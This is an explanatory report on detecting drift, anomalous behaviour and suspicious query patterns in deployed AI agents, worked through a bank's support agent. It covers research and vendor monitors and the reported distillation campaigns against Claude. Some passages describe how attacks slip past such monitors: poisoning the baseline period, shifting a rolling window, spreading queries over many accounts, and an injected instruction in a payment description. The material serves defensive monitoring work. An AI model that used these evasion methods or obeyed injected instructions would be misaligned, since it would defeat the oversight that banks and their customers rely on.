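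A difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming benchmark, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a service runs a faithful copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that the test covers only the prompts an auditor tries.

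Newer tests are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. At the prices they used, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public parameters. They could not confirm most of the suspected changes. Two of the four providers they asked didn't reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

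Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace report these probabilities. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* works without them. It searches for prompts where two tokens are so nearly tied that the model gives two different first words at temperature zero. Such near-ties also caused the varying answers about Richard Feynman. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

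If a prompt has two equally likely replies, three replies to it will all be identical by chance a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore use five prompts, and in a live trial they counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes among 53 services in 23 days. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different model. They found suitable prompts for about three quarters of the 131 services they examined.

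The bank can use these tests to detect a change, but not to predict whether its customers will get worse answers. The tests cost pennies to run, and an alarm is still a good reason to rerun a more expensive set of refund cases.

### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Even a model's own developer can take weeks to find a fault in its service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that made its Claude models perform worse that August and September:

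- From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so an answer in English might suddenly contain a Thai word.
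- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs for Anthropic's chips. The system could then discard the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and settings, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried updates on small groups of users first, but none of this caught the faults. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the problem began.

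A rough calculation shows why a benchmark could miss the first fault. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 70% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, average accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, Anthropic would need to ask roughly 550,000 questions before the change and as many again after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,400 questions each time would be enough. The questions would also have to pass through the same routing system as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its live systems and make them more sensitive.

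The average also understated the harm to some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A monitor that compared users might have found the pattern sooner than one that tracked only the average.

A new wave of complaints came in 2026, when the model itself was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and released a separate update with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. In April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of evaluations later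 showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic says that users' reports ultimately allowed it to find the problems.

Test messages sent directly to the model wouldn't have revealed any of these changes. The bank should therefore send its test messages through the whole agent, with the same prompt, tools and stored conversation that a customer's session would use. Some test sessions should also include a pause of more than an hour, because the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle that long.

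## How behavioural baselines are set for queries and data flows

Every test for drift compares recent sessions with earlier ones, so the bank has to decide which earlier sessions to treat as normal. It can use these to build a behavioural baseline, such as the number of account records the agent usually reads or the systems it usually sends data to. Security engineers have built baselines for ordinary software since the 1980s, but these methods work much less well on agents, which rarely do a job the same way twice.

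### Usual behaviour and permitted behaviour

A baseline describes what a system usually does, which may differ from what its specification says it should do. The bank's rule that refunds above £500 need approval is a specification, and it would still apply if the agent broke it every day. But if the agent has misquoted the overdraft fee in 5% of sessions since launch, a baseline learned from those sessions will include the misquotes as normal behaviour.

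A benchmark score measures how often an agent completes a chosen set of tasks, so it doesn't describe ordinary use either. Two agents could both score 90% while one reads six records to settle a dispute and the other reads sixty. Their scores wouldn't help the bank decide whether a session that read sixty records was unusual.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which evaluates ways of finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, includes a test case in which behaviour doesn't show what is authorised. An agent and an ordinary program run the same script through the same command shell and make the same pattern of connections. They differ only in the remote service they connect to, so a detector that ignores the service must flag both or neither. The paper concludes that authorisation is "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour".

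### Denning's profiles and Forrest's sequences

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out an influential early model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that anyone exploiting a weakness in a computer system would use the system abnormally, so a monitor could detect intruders without knowing their methods. In her model, a profile describes how a subject, usually a person, behaves towards an object, such as a file or program. It holds a measured quantity, for example how many records the person reads from the file, and a statistical rule for judging new values. One of these rules flags a value x if

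|x − m| > d × s

where m is the mean of the earlier values, s is their standard deviation and d is a number the operator chooses.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. To build a profile, they slid a short window along the recording and noted which calls followed which, and how many places later. Their worked example is a normal run of eight calls:

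open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Suppose the window pairs each call with the next three, and a new run has "open" in place of the second "mmap". Four pairs in the new run are missing from the database, including one "open" directly after another. A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

The main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers wrote 112 messages to cover as many normal uses as they could think of, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. A window of six calls reduced this recording to about 1,500 database entries. Almost all the new patterns appeared in the first 3,000 calls. When the researchers compared seven other programs with sendmail's database, between 4.8% and 32.1% of the pairs didn't match. Successful attacks on sendmail produced smaller mismatches, from 0.3% to 4.2%, but normal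 messages produced none.

Normal messages scored zero because the researchers had added every mismatch they found to the database. They hadn't yet tried the method on a busy mail server, so the results don't show how often ordinary mail would raise an alarm.

Other researchers at the time formally specified which operations each program was allowed to perform. Forrest and colleagues avoided that work by learning from examples, but their baseline then included whatever the examples contained. They ignored the values passed with each call and expected to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account. At the bank, a refund to the wrong customer can involve exactly the same sequence of tool calls as a refund to the right one.

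Forrest and colleagues expected many programs to behave consistently because most programs have static code that makes system calls at fixed places. A language model that chooses each action afresh doesn't have this property.

### A baseline for disputed charges

Suppose the bank wants to know when its agent reads far more customer data than a job requires. It might make these choices:

| Decision | The bank's choice |
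|---|---|
| Unit | One session |
| Feature | Number of account records read |
| Observation window | Four weeks |
| Comparison group | Sessions about disputed charges |
| Normal range | Median of 6, 99.9th percentile of 40 |
| Review of the learning data | Staff read the traces of all sessions above 40 |
| Deviation limit | More than 40 records |
| Relearning | After each release, and at least every three months |

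The unit determines which kinds of misuse the bank can detect. A fraudster who gets the agent to read 35 records in each of fifty sessions stays within the limit for each session, but a count per customer would reach 1,750. The bank therefore needs several baselines for the same feature. It also needs baselines for queries, such as the number of messages each customer sends in a day, because thousands of small variations on one question may come from someone trying to copy the model.

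The choice of feature matters just as much. This baseline gives the same score to an agent that reads 38 records from one account and an agent that reads one record from each of 38 accounts. The bank could add the number of accounts as a second feature. But if no customer should ever receive another customer's data, the bank would do better to make that a rule.

A four-week window includes weekends, paydays and the end of a month, but not the December rush of questions about overseas shops. Disputes make up a fifth of the bank's 100,000 daily sessions, so the window contains 560,000 dispute sessions.

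The bank compares disputes only with other disputes because they require the agent to read more records. Suppose sessions about payments and cards almost never involve more than nine records. If the bank pooled all its sessions, nearly all of the top 0.1% would be disputes, and the limit might be about 30. A payment question on which the agent read 25 records would then pass unnoticed. The bank must also assign sessions to groups in a way that customers can't easily manipulate, because a fraudster will mention a disputed charge if that is enough to get the higher limit.

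The bank could estimate the normal range from Denning's mean and standard deviation, but record counts usually have a long tail, and a few enormous sessions can inflate the standard deviation. Whatever the distribution, at most 1/d² of values can lie more than d standard deviations from the mean. With d = 4, that limit is one in sixteen, or up to 1,250 alarms a day for 20,000 disputes. A percentile lets the bank choose roughly how many alarms to expect. If nothing changes, about 20 disputes a day will exceed the 99.9th percentile. The bank has enough data to estimate that percentile because 560 of the learning sessions lie above it. With only 1,000 sessions, the estimate would depend on a single session.

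Staff should read those 560 traces before the bank sets the limit. Suppose a gang had run 700 dispute sessions through the agent over the four weeks, each reading 300 records, and almost no honest session had read as many. The gang's sessions would fill the top 0.1%, so the 99.9th percentile would be 300. A monitor that flagged only sessions above that limit would never flag the gang's sessions. The median would still be about 6, so the bank couldn't detect the gang from that either.

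With the limit at 40, the monitor flags a session in which the agent read 212 records, about 35 times the median, to answer a question about one £12 charge. The customer may have asked whether she had ever paid this company before, which would be a good reason to search two years of payments. Or the company may have hidden an instruction in its payment description telling the agent to collect the account's history. The count is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the trace to find out which happened.

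### Routes for data

*Statement 38* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to monitor the security of their AI systems. Its measures for preventing data loss include monitoring data access and usage, and looking for anomalies. It gives no method for deciding what is anomalous.

For data flows, the bank can list each route from source to destination and record separately whether anyone permitted it and how much traffic it usually carries.

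| From | To | Permitted? | Sessions a day while learning | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account records | Customer's chat | Yes | 88,000–97,000 | 93,000 |
| Account records | Fraud team's case files | Yes | 150–250 | 1,900 |
| Account records | Card network's dispute service | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| Account records | An outside email address | No | 0 | 1 |
| Customers' messages | An analytics company's server | No | 400–600 | 510 |

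A list of permitted destinations is enough to stop the email, but the bank needs a baseline to notice the unusual traffic to the fraud team. Although that route is old and permitted, today's volume is about eight times the highest the bank saw while learning the baseline. The cause might be a real wave of fraud, a faulty loop in the agent, or someone copying customer data through a route that nobody questions.

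The route to the card network's service is new, and the monitor can detect it from a single session because it only has to check whether the route is in its records, much as Forrest's database records whether one call has ever followed another. If one session in a million had used this route during the four weeks, the bank would have had a 94% chance of seeing it at least once. A first appearance therefore usually means that something has changed, though the change may just be a newly released feature. An agent with 30 tools also has 870 possible routes from one tool to another, and harmless first uses of rare routes may keep appearing for months.

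Detecting an unusual volume takes longer, because the monitor has to count for a while and needs a measure of how much the count normally varies. The table counts sessions, so a session that sends 50,000 customers' records to the fraud team's files adds only one to the count. The bank should therefore also measure the amount of data sent.

Customers' messages have been going to the analytics company throughout the learning period, perhaps because a developer added the connection for debugging and forgot to remove it. The traffic matches the baseline, so only a check against the list of permitted routes shows that it isn't allowed.

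Even a complete table of routes depends on knowing where data came from, which is hard once it has passed through a language model. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) infers routes from logs by looking for text from one tool's response in the inputs to a later tool. A match requires only that one of the response's first five words reappear, provided the word has more than four characters. The method skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches, so it would miss data from a long bank statement. It would also miss data that the agent had paraphrased. Information-flow designs such as FIDES are more reliable because they label data when the agent first receives it.

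### Agents that never do the same thing twice

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested STIDE, a direct descendant of Forrest's method, on agents that work on a user's own computer. The attacks corrupted the agents' memory, instructions or settings. STIDE learned from 176 normal runs, with a separate profile for each of four kinds of work, and flagged any sequence of six system calls it hadn't seen before. It caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of 60 normal runs, so it barely distinguished between the two.

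STIDE flagged 26 of the 28 normal runs in which the agent hadn't changed its memory, instructions or settings, evidently because it was reacting to new ways of doing ordinary work. The same study used a simpler baseline, the size and timing of file changes, to measure how much a good comparison group helps. A single baseline for all kinds of work raised an alarm on 10 of the 60 normal runs. Using a separate baseline for each kind reduced this to 7 and raised detection from 19 to 20 of the 23 attacks that this method could assess. It couldn't assess the other 32 attacks.

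Sequences of tool calls are more regular than system calls, and a detector can allow for harmless changes in their order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that directs a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to orthopaedics and psychiatry, and may look up either department first. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable, then splits each trace into short units, one for each department. A language model summarises when each unit normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one in the wrong circumstances, such as foot pain leading to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

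The researchers tested TraceAegis on two agents they had built, one for the clinic and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 96.3% of the abnormal clinic traces with a precision of 96.7%, while DeepSeek-V3 on its own found 77.7%. The published scores imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal traces, compared with about 146 without the levels, so allowing for harmless changes in order prevented most of the false alarms. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal team had created.

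These are good results, but they come from agents with a regular workflow. The clinic's agent nearly always reads the symptoms, finds the departments and fetches their checklists. A false-alarm rate of 10 in 300 would produce about 3,300 false alarms a day at the bank.

For other agents, the order of calls may matter less than their content. Zavrak trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from a benchmark of 80 tasks. A network given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the inputs reached an AUROC of 0.640, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The same type of network reached 0.917 when it was also given embeddings of each tool's input and output text. A simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975 using the embeddings alone. The attacks mostly changed what the tools received and returned, not which tools the agent used. A bank that recorded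 only counts and tool names, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, would be unlikely to detect a substituted account number.

Even the embeddings were poor at detecting the subtlest attacks. One detector caught 36.8% of cases when an attacker changed only a tool's input, compared with 86.9% when both the input and the response had changed. On another benchmark, with shorter sessions and less obvious attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784, and the simpler methods had false-alarm rates of 21% to 31%.

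Zavrak also found that testing a detector on tasks it saw in training can greatly inflate its score. When sessions from the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, the AUROC with names and lengths alone rose from 0.640 to 0.898, apparently because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task. The bank should therefore test its baseline on kinds of requests that were absent from the learning period. The scores in this study may still be too high, because all the attacks targeted one language model while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. It also learned from labelled attacks, which a new deployment won't have.

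Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, compared behavioural profiles directly with a specification, which is a plan for each task. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model lists the tools that the user's request should need, and ordinary code then checks every call against the list. The profiles tracked how often the agent used each tool, how varied the tool's inputs were and how much time passed between calls. They measured how far recent behaviour was from normal, relative to how much each feature usually varies.

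In sessions where an attacker had hijacked the agent for one or two tasks, the plan detected 76% of the attacks and the profiles detected between 7% and 12%. All of them were set to flag 5% of harmless cases, and random alarms at that rate would have caught 5% of the attacks. The profiles probably did badly because a few malicious calls hardly change an average over 20 calls.

The profiles also needed 20 events before they could start scoring, but a typical run in AgentDojo, the source of the recordings, has only three to five. Shavit had to join 20 to 30 tasks into one long session to test them. The bank's sessions average 20 events, so a profile like this would become active around the end of an average session.

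On recordings of an older agent, the strictest version of the plan cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. When Shavit dropped the rules about order and let the agent read the user's own data freely, the plan blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. Shavit exempted these reads on the reasoning that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. At the bank, though, the agent sends every answer to a customer who may be a fraudster, so a baseline for the number of records read would cover activity that this plan exempts.

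### When the history is missing or wrong

A new agent has no past sessions from which to set a baseline. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour by exercising as many ordinary uses of a program as possible and by recording real use. The bank could start with the 2,000 test sessions it wrote before release, which would probably show most of the routes the agent's data takes. But if a fifth of them were disputes, the bank would have only 400 dispute sessions, too few to estimate the frequency of behaviour that occurs in one dispute in a thousand.

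At 20,000 disputes a day, real customers would soon supply the missing numbers, but the bank still needs the four weeks to cover different times of the month. An agent that handles 50 sessions a day for the bank's own staff takes 20 days to reach 1,000 sessions, so the bank would have to settle for a lower percentile or borrow a baseline from a similar agent. In the meantime, written rules work from the first session, and the bank can let the statistical monitor raise alarms without blocking anything until staff have seen whether the alarms make sense.

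New releases make a baseline out of date. Suppose an update makes the agent read the last twelve months of payments instead of the last three, and the median number of records rises from 6 to 24. The old limit of 40 might then flag thousands of ordinary disputes a day. If the bank releases an update every two weeks, it will never have four weeks of sessions from a single version. Forrest and colleagues handled different versions of sendmail by running their standard messages on each one and building a new database. The bank could run the same recorded requests through the old and new agents before a release and set provisional limits from the difference. If it released the new version to 5% of customers first, it would collect 1,000 disputes a day to check those limits.

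The opposite mistake is to keep behaviour in the baseline after the agent has stopped showing it. In TraceAegis, new traces can add relationships between tools but never remove them. Unless the operator rebuilds the profile, it will keep accepting the behaviour of every earlier version of the agent. A rolling window avoids this by dropping old sessions, but it also lets an attacker move the limit gradually.

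Reviewing the learning data doesn't always remove misconduct. At the bank, staff read only the most extreme sessions, so they would find the gang that read 300 records at a time, but not an agent that refused valid refunds in sessions of ordinary length. Stolen credentials are another problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker using an agent's identity can evade detectors tuned to normal behaviour. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action.

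### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In September 2026, Google offered some cloud customers a preview of a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour in agents running on its platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses simple statistical and machine-learning detectors to pick out unusual sessions. The second examines those sessions, decides whether they are a threat and explains why in ordinary language. The third looks at individual tool calls and their inputs. The service looks for misuse of tools, abuse of permissions, failures that spread or repeat in loops, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing power.

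Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an agent that looks up a company's stock. Someone requests the stock list in batches of 100, and the agent keeps using one tool until it has fetched the whole catalogue. It makes no errors and breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual enough for the first layer to detect. This closely resembles the bank's session with 212 records. A language model that reads the conversation may be able to determine whether the customer asked for that much data.

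The layers save money because the expensive analysis covers only the sessions that the cheap detectors select. But the second layer never examines a session that the first doesn't select. Zavrak's results suggest that this could be a serious gap if the first layer relies on counts and tool names. Google Cloud requires customers to record the full text of prompts and responses, but its overview doesn't specify which layers use the text, and it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

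The service analyses logs separately from the running agent to avoid slowing the agent down. It therefore can't block a refund before the money leaves. It also can't enrol an agent that has produced no data, so a bank couldn't use it on a new agent's first session.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google runs its baseline-based anomaly monitor alongside an older service that looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to internet addresses with a bad reputation. According to Pogorelec, Google is also developing a way for customers to define anomalies for their own business, using both plain-language descriptions and fixed rules, and to test these definitions on past traffic. Such rules would add a specification to the baseline.

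### What security teams report

In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of security professionals about behavioural monitoring. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly half said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. Although 76.2% kept baselines for how people sign in, only about half kept them for agents. Asked where they would invest most over the next two years, 43% chose AI agents, more than three times the share for the next most common answer.

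Abnormal AI sells behavioural security products, so it benefits if companies think they need better baselines. The survey answers are also people's opinions of their own organisations rather than measurements of what their monitors caught. About 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities, which include agents, than from people. Some of this confidence is probably misplaced, because the organisations were less likely to have baselines for software identities than for people.

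The report's interviews are more informative about the practical difficulties. A security leader in healthcare described authorised users who might log in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year, so a monitor could mistake their return for an intrusion. The security chief of a software company described a harder case, an agent that existed for only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see such an agent's traffic but be unable to tell which agent had sent it, let alone whether it was normal for that agent.

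## Anomalous query patterns and what they reveal

Some misuse doesn't show up in any single session. A customer asking the bank's agent whether it can refund a £180 hotel charge is not suspicious. But if one account sends 400 versions of that question in an evening, changing a few words each time, someone is probably looking for a wording that produces a refund. A monitor can detect this only by comparing queries with one another. It can look at their number, spacing in time and similarity, and at how much of the range of possible questions they cover.

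### The traces of different kinds of misuse

Model extraction means copying a model by training another on its outputs, which takes thousands of varied answers. The usual sign is a set of queries that covers an unusually wide range of topics. Ordinary customers keep asking about the same few things, so 1,000 of their questions might cover only 150 topics, while 1,000 from someone copying the model might cover 900, because repeated answers add little to the training data. But someone who wants to copy only one ability, such as settling disputes, will instead send many similar tasks in that area.

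Someone searching for inputs that cause errors usually starts from one message and alters it slightly each time, leaving a series of near-duplicates. Bulk extraction of stored data repeats almost the same wording with different reference numbers, so an account that asks about charges 50001, 50002, 50003 and so on is probably collecting records. Automated use of stolen accounts tends to show in the timing and in links between accounts. For example, a program may answer every reply within two seconds, before a customer would have finished reading it, and do so all night from 300 accounts that share one device.

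These signs often occur together, since a thief may use stolen accounts to collect records. To detect them, the bank has to choose features and time windows, as it does for any other baseline.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

Early methods for detecting such patterns targeted image classifiers. At the time, people who copied a classifier in experiments usually had few real images, so they made more by altering the ones they had. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector that exploits this. For each new image from a client, it finds the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class and records the distance between the two. Distances between random points in a limited space nearly follow a normal distribution, and the researchers expected the distances between honest clients' queries to do the same. An attacker chooses how far to alter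 each image, so the distances between an attacker's queries cluster around a few values.

Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme ones and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic for the rest:

W = (Σ a_i d_(i))² / Σ (d_i − m)²

Here d_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, m is the mean distance, and the a_i are constants based on the values a normal distribution would produce. W is close to 1 if the distances are normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

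Juuti and colleagues tested it on a model that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises road signs. They used two published attacks, named after Tramèr and Papernot, and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. This is how many queries each attack made before PRADA detected it:

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Road signs, δ = 0.87 | Road signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
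| Papernot | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| COLOR | Not tested | 550 | 440 |

All the attacks except Tramèr's began with real images, about 100 for the digits and 430 for the road signs. At the higher thresholds, PRADA detected these attacks within about 30 altered images. Tramèr's attack took much longer to detect because it sent 5,000 random images before the attacker began choosing queries.

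To measure false alarms, the researchers simulated 30 honest clients who each sent 6,000 images, and counted the share of 50-image blocks that raised an alarm. No blocks did for the digit model at a threshold of 0.96 or the road-sign model at 0.87. But at 0.87 PRADA missed T-RND, so the paper's main result of 100% detection with no false positives applies only to attacks that others had already published. A threshold of 0.94 raised alarms on 0.1% of blocks. Each client's 6,000 images fill 120 blocks, so up to 12% of honest clients could trigger a false alarm at that rate.

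The 0.1% figure excludes the most realistic test, in which a car photographs the same road sign 30 times as it approaches. Photographs of the same sign are much closer to each other than to photographs of other signs, so the distances don't follow a bell curve. PRADA raised many false alarms on these sequences, and Juuti and colleagues concede that it may not be reliable in every setting.

*D-ADD* (2025) found a more basic weakness when it tested PRADA against KnockoffNets, an attack that sends natural images from an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothing sent to the digit model. The distances no longer separated malicious clients from honest ones. *D-ADD* concludes that PRADA works against attacks based on altered images but is unsuitable for detecting copying in general. A copier who has plenty of real images, or real questions, doesn't need to send altered ones.

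### Near-duplicates and stateful detection

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. For instance, tiny changes to a photograph of a dog may make the model label it a cat. An attacker who can't see inside the model has to find the right changes by trial and error, which can take thousands of nearly identical queries.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes detecting attacks by looking for similar queries from the same user. The detector is "stateful" because it stores each user's earlier queries. A neural network turns every image into an embedding of 256 numbers, which changes little when the image's brightness or rotation is adjusted, for example. The detector calculates the average distance between each new image's embedding and those of the 50 most similar images the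 user has already sent. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the operator can close the account.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if a user sent them all in random order. One standard attack, the boundary attack, needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 288 alarms. Another, NES, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each alarm. Both set off one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison.

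Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by disguising each query. The most effective disguise, produced by a neural network they had trained for the purpose, cut alarms to 97 per successful attack, or to 12 if the detector compared the images pixel by pixel. The detector can't stop an attacker who prepares adversarial examples offline on a substitute model. It is also of little use against someone who wants the model to make any mistake, because the classifier was right 92% of the time and about 13 random images would be enough to find an error.

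The detection results are more reliable than the false-alarm figure, because training images in random order contain few near-duplicates, while real users may send many. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) makes this criticism of detectors that compare individual queries. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more honest users, a trade-off that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses mathematically. Detection rates on images also may not hold for other data. In tests on malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that an attack usually got past earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time, compared with at most about 18% for a defence designed for malware.

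Spreading activity over many accounts weakens any detector that examines each account separately. Blacklight, a later detector, therefore compares each query with those from all users. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested it on a mixture of attacks, ordinary photographs and stills from fixed cameras. With its recommended settings and the larger of two image sizes, 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless on average. Most of these were camera stills, which look alike because the background never changes. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but made it miss many more attacks.

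Lee and colleagues also propose checking whether the model's answers follow a trend. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the model's confidence in its original label shifts steadily as the attack proceeds. A camera, by contrast, takes the same pictures whatever the model's answers are. With this extra check, their detector flagged none of 300 harmless sequences, including 100 made of camera stills. The equivalent at the bank would be to check whether the wording of an account's requests changes after each refusal. But honest customers also rephrase requests after a refusal, so the check would probably work less well there.

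### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

The best-known cases of suspicious query patterns involve distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI said that month that they had also been targets. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the online publication Lawfare.

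The Claude campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could easily reach, but they stood out when Anthropic compared accounts. In one example, Anthropic describes variations of a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The prompt, which any business might send, is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic also found accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The operators used some prompts to get Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is useful for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

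Anthropic identified the companies mainly from evidence outside the prompts, such as IP addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these attributions, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its detectors. Anthropic also has a stake in these claims, since it competes with the three firms and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

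US security agencies made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's post. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They advise AI companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business.

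Some details in the advisory can't be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

### How much did distillation help?

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputed similar claims in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's post. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimates Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. But he doubts it was crucial, because the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from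 its own attempts rather than another model's answers.

The disagreement continued after the advisory. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a US official as saying Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

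A provider's query logs show which answers it sent, but not how much those answers improved another model. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to that improvement. Lambert points out that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse, but a small set of good answers may be valuable. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A monitor designed to find campaigns of millions of exchanges would be unlikely to detect 5,000.

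### Benchmarks, archives and product launches

Many honest users produce the same patterns. Suppose a researcher runs each of the 1,319 problems in a mathematics benchmark twenty times to measure how consistent a model is. She would send 26,380 evenly spaced queries, probably from one new account, with the same instructions every time and no follow-up questions. The wide coverage and requests for step-by-step reasoning would look like distillation, and the repeated questions would trigger a near-duplicate detector. If she publishes the model's answers, somebody else may train a model on them, so even she doesn't know whether her queries will contribute to distillation.

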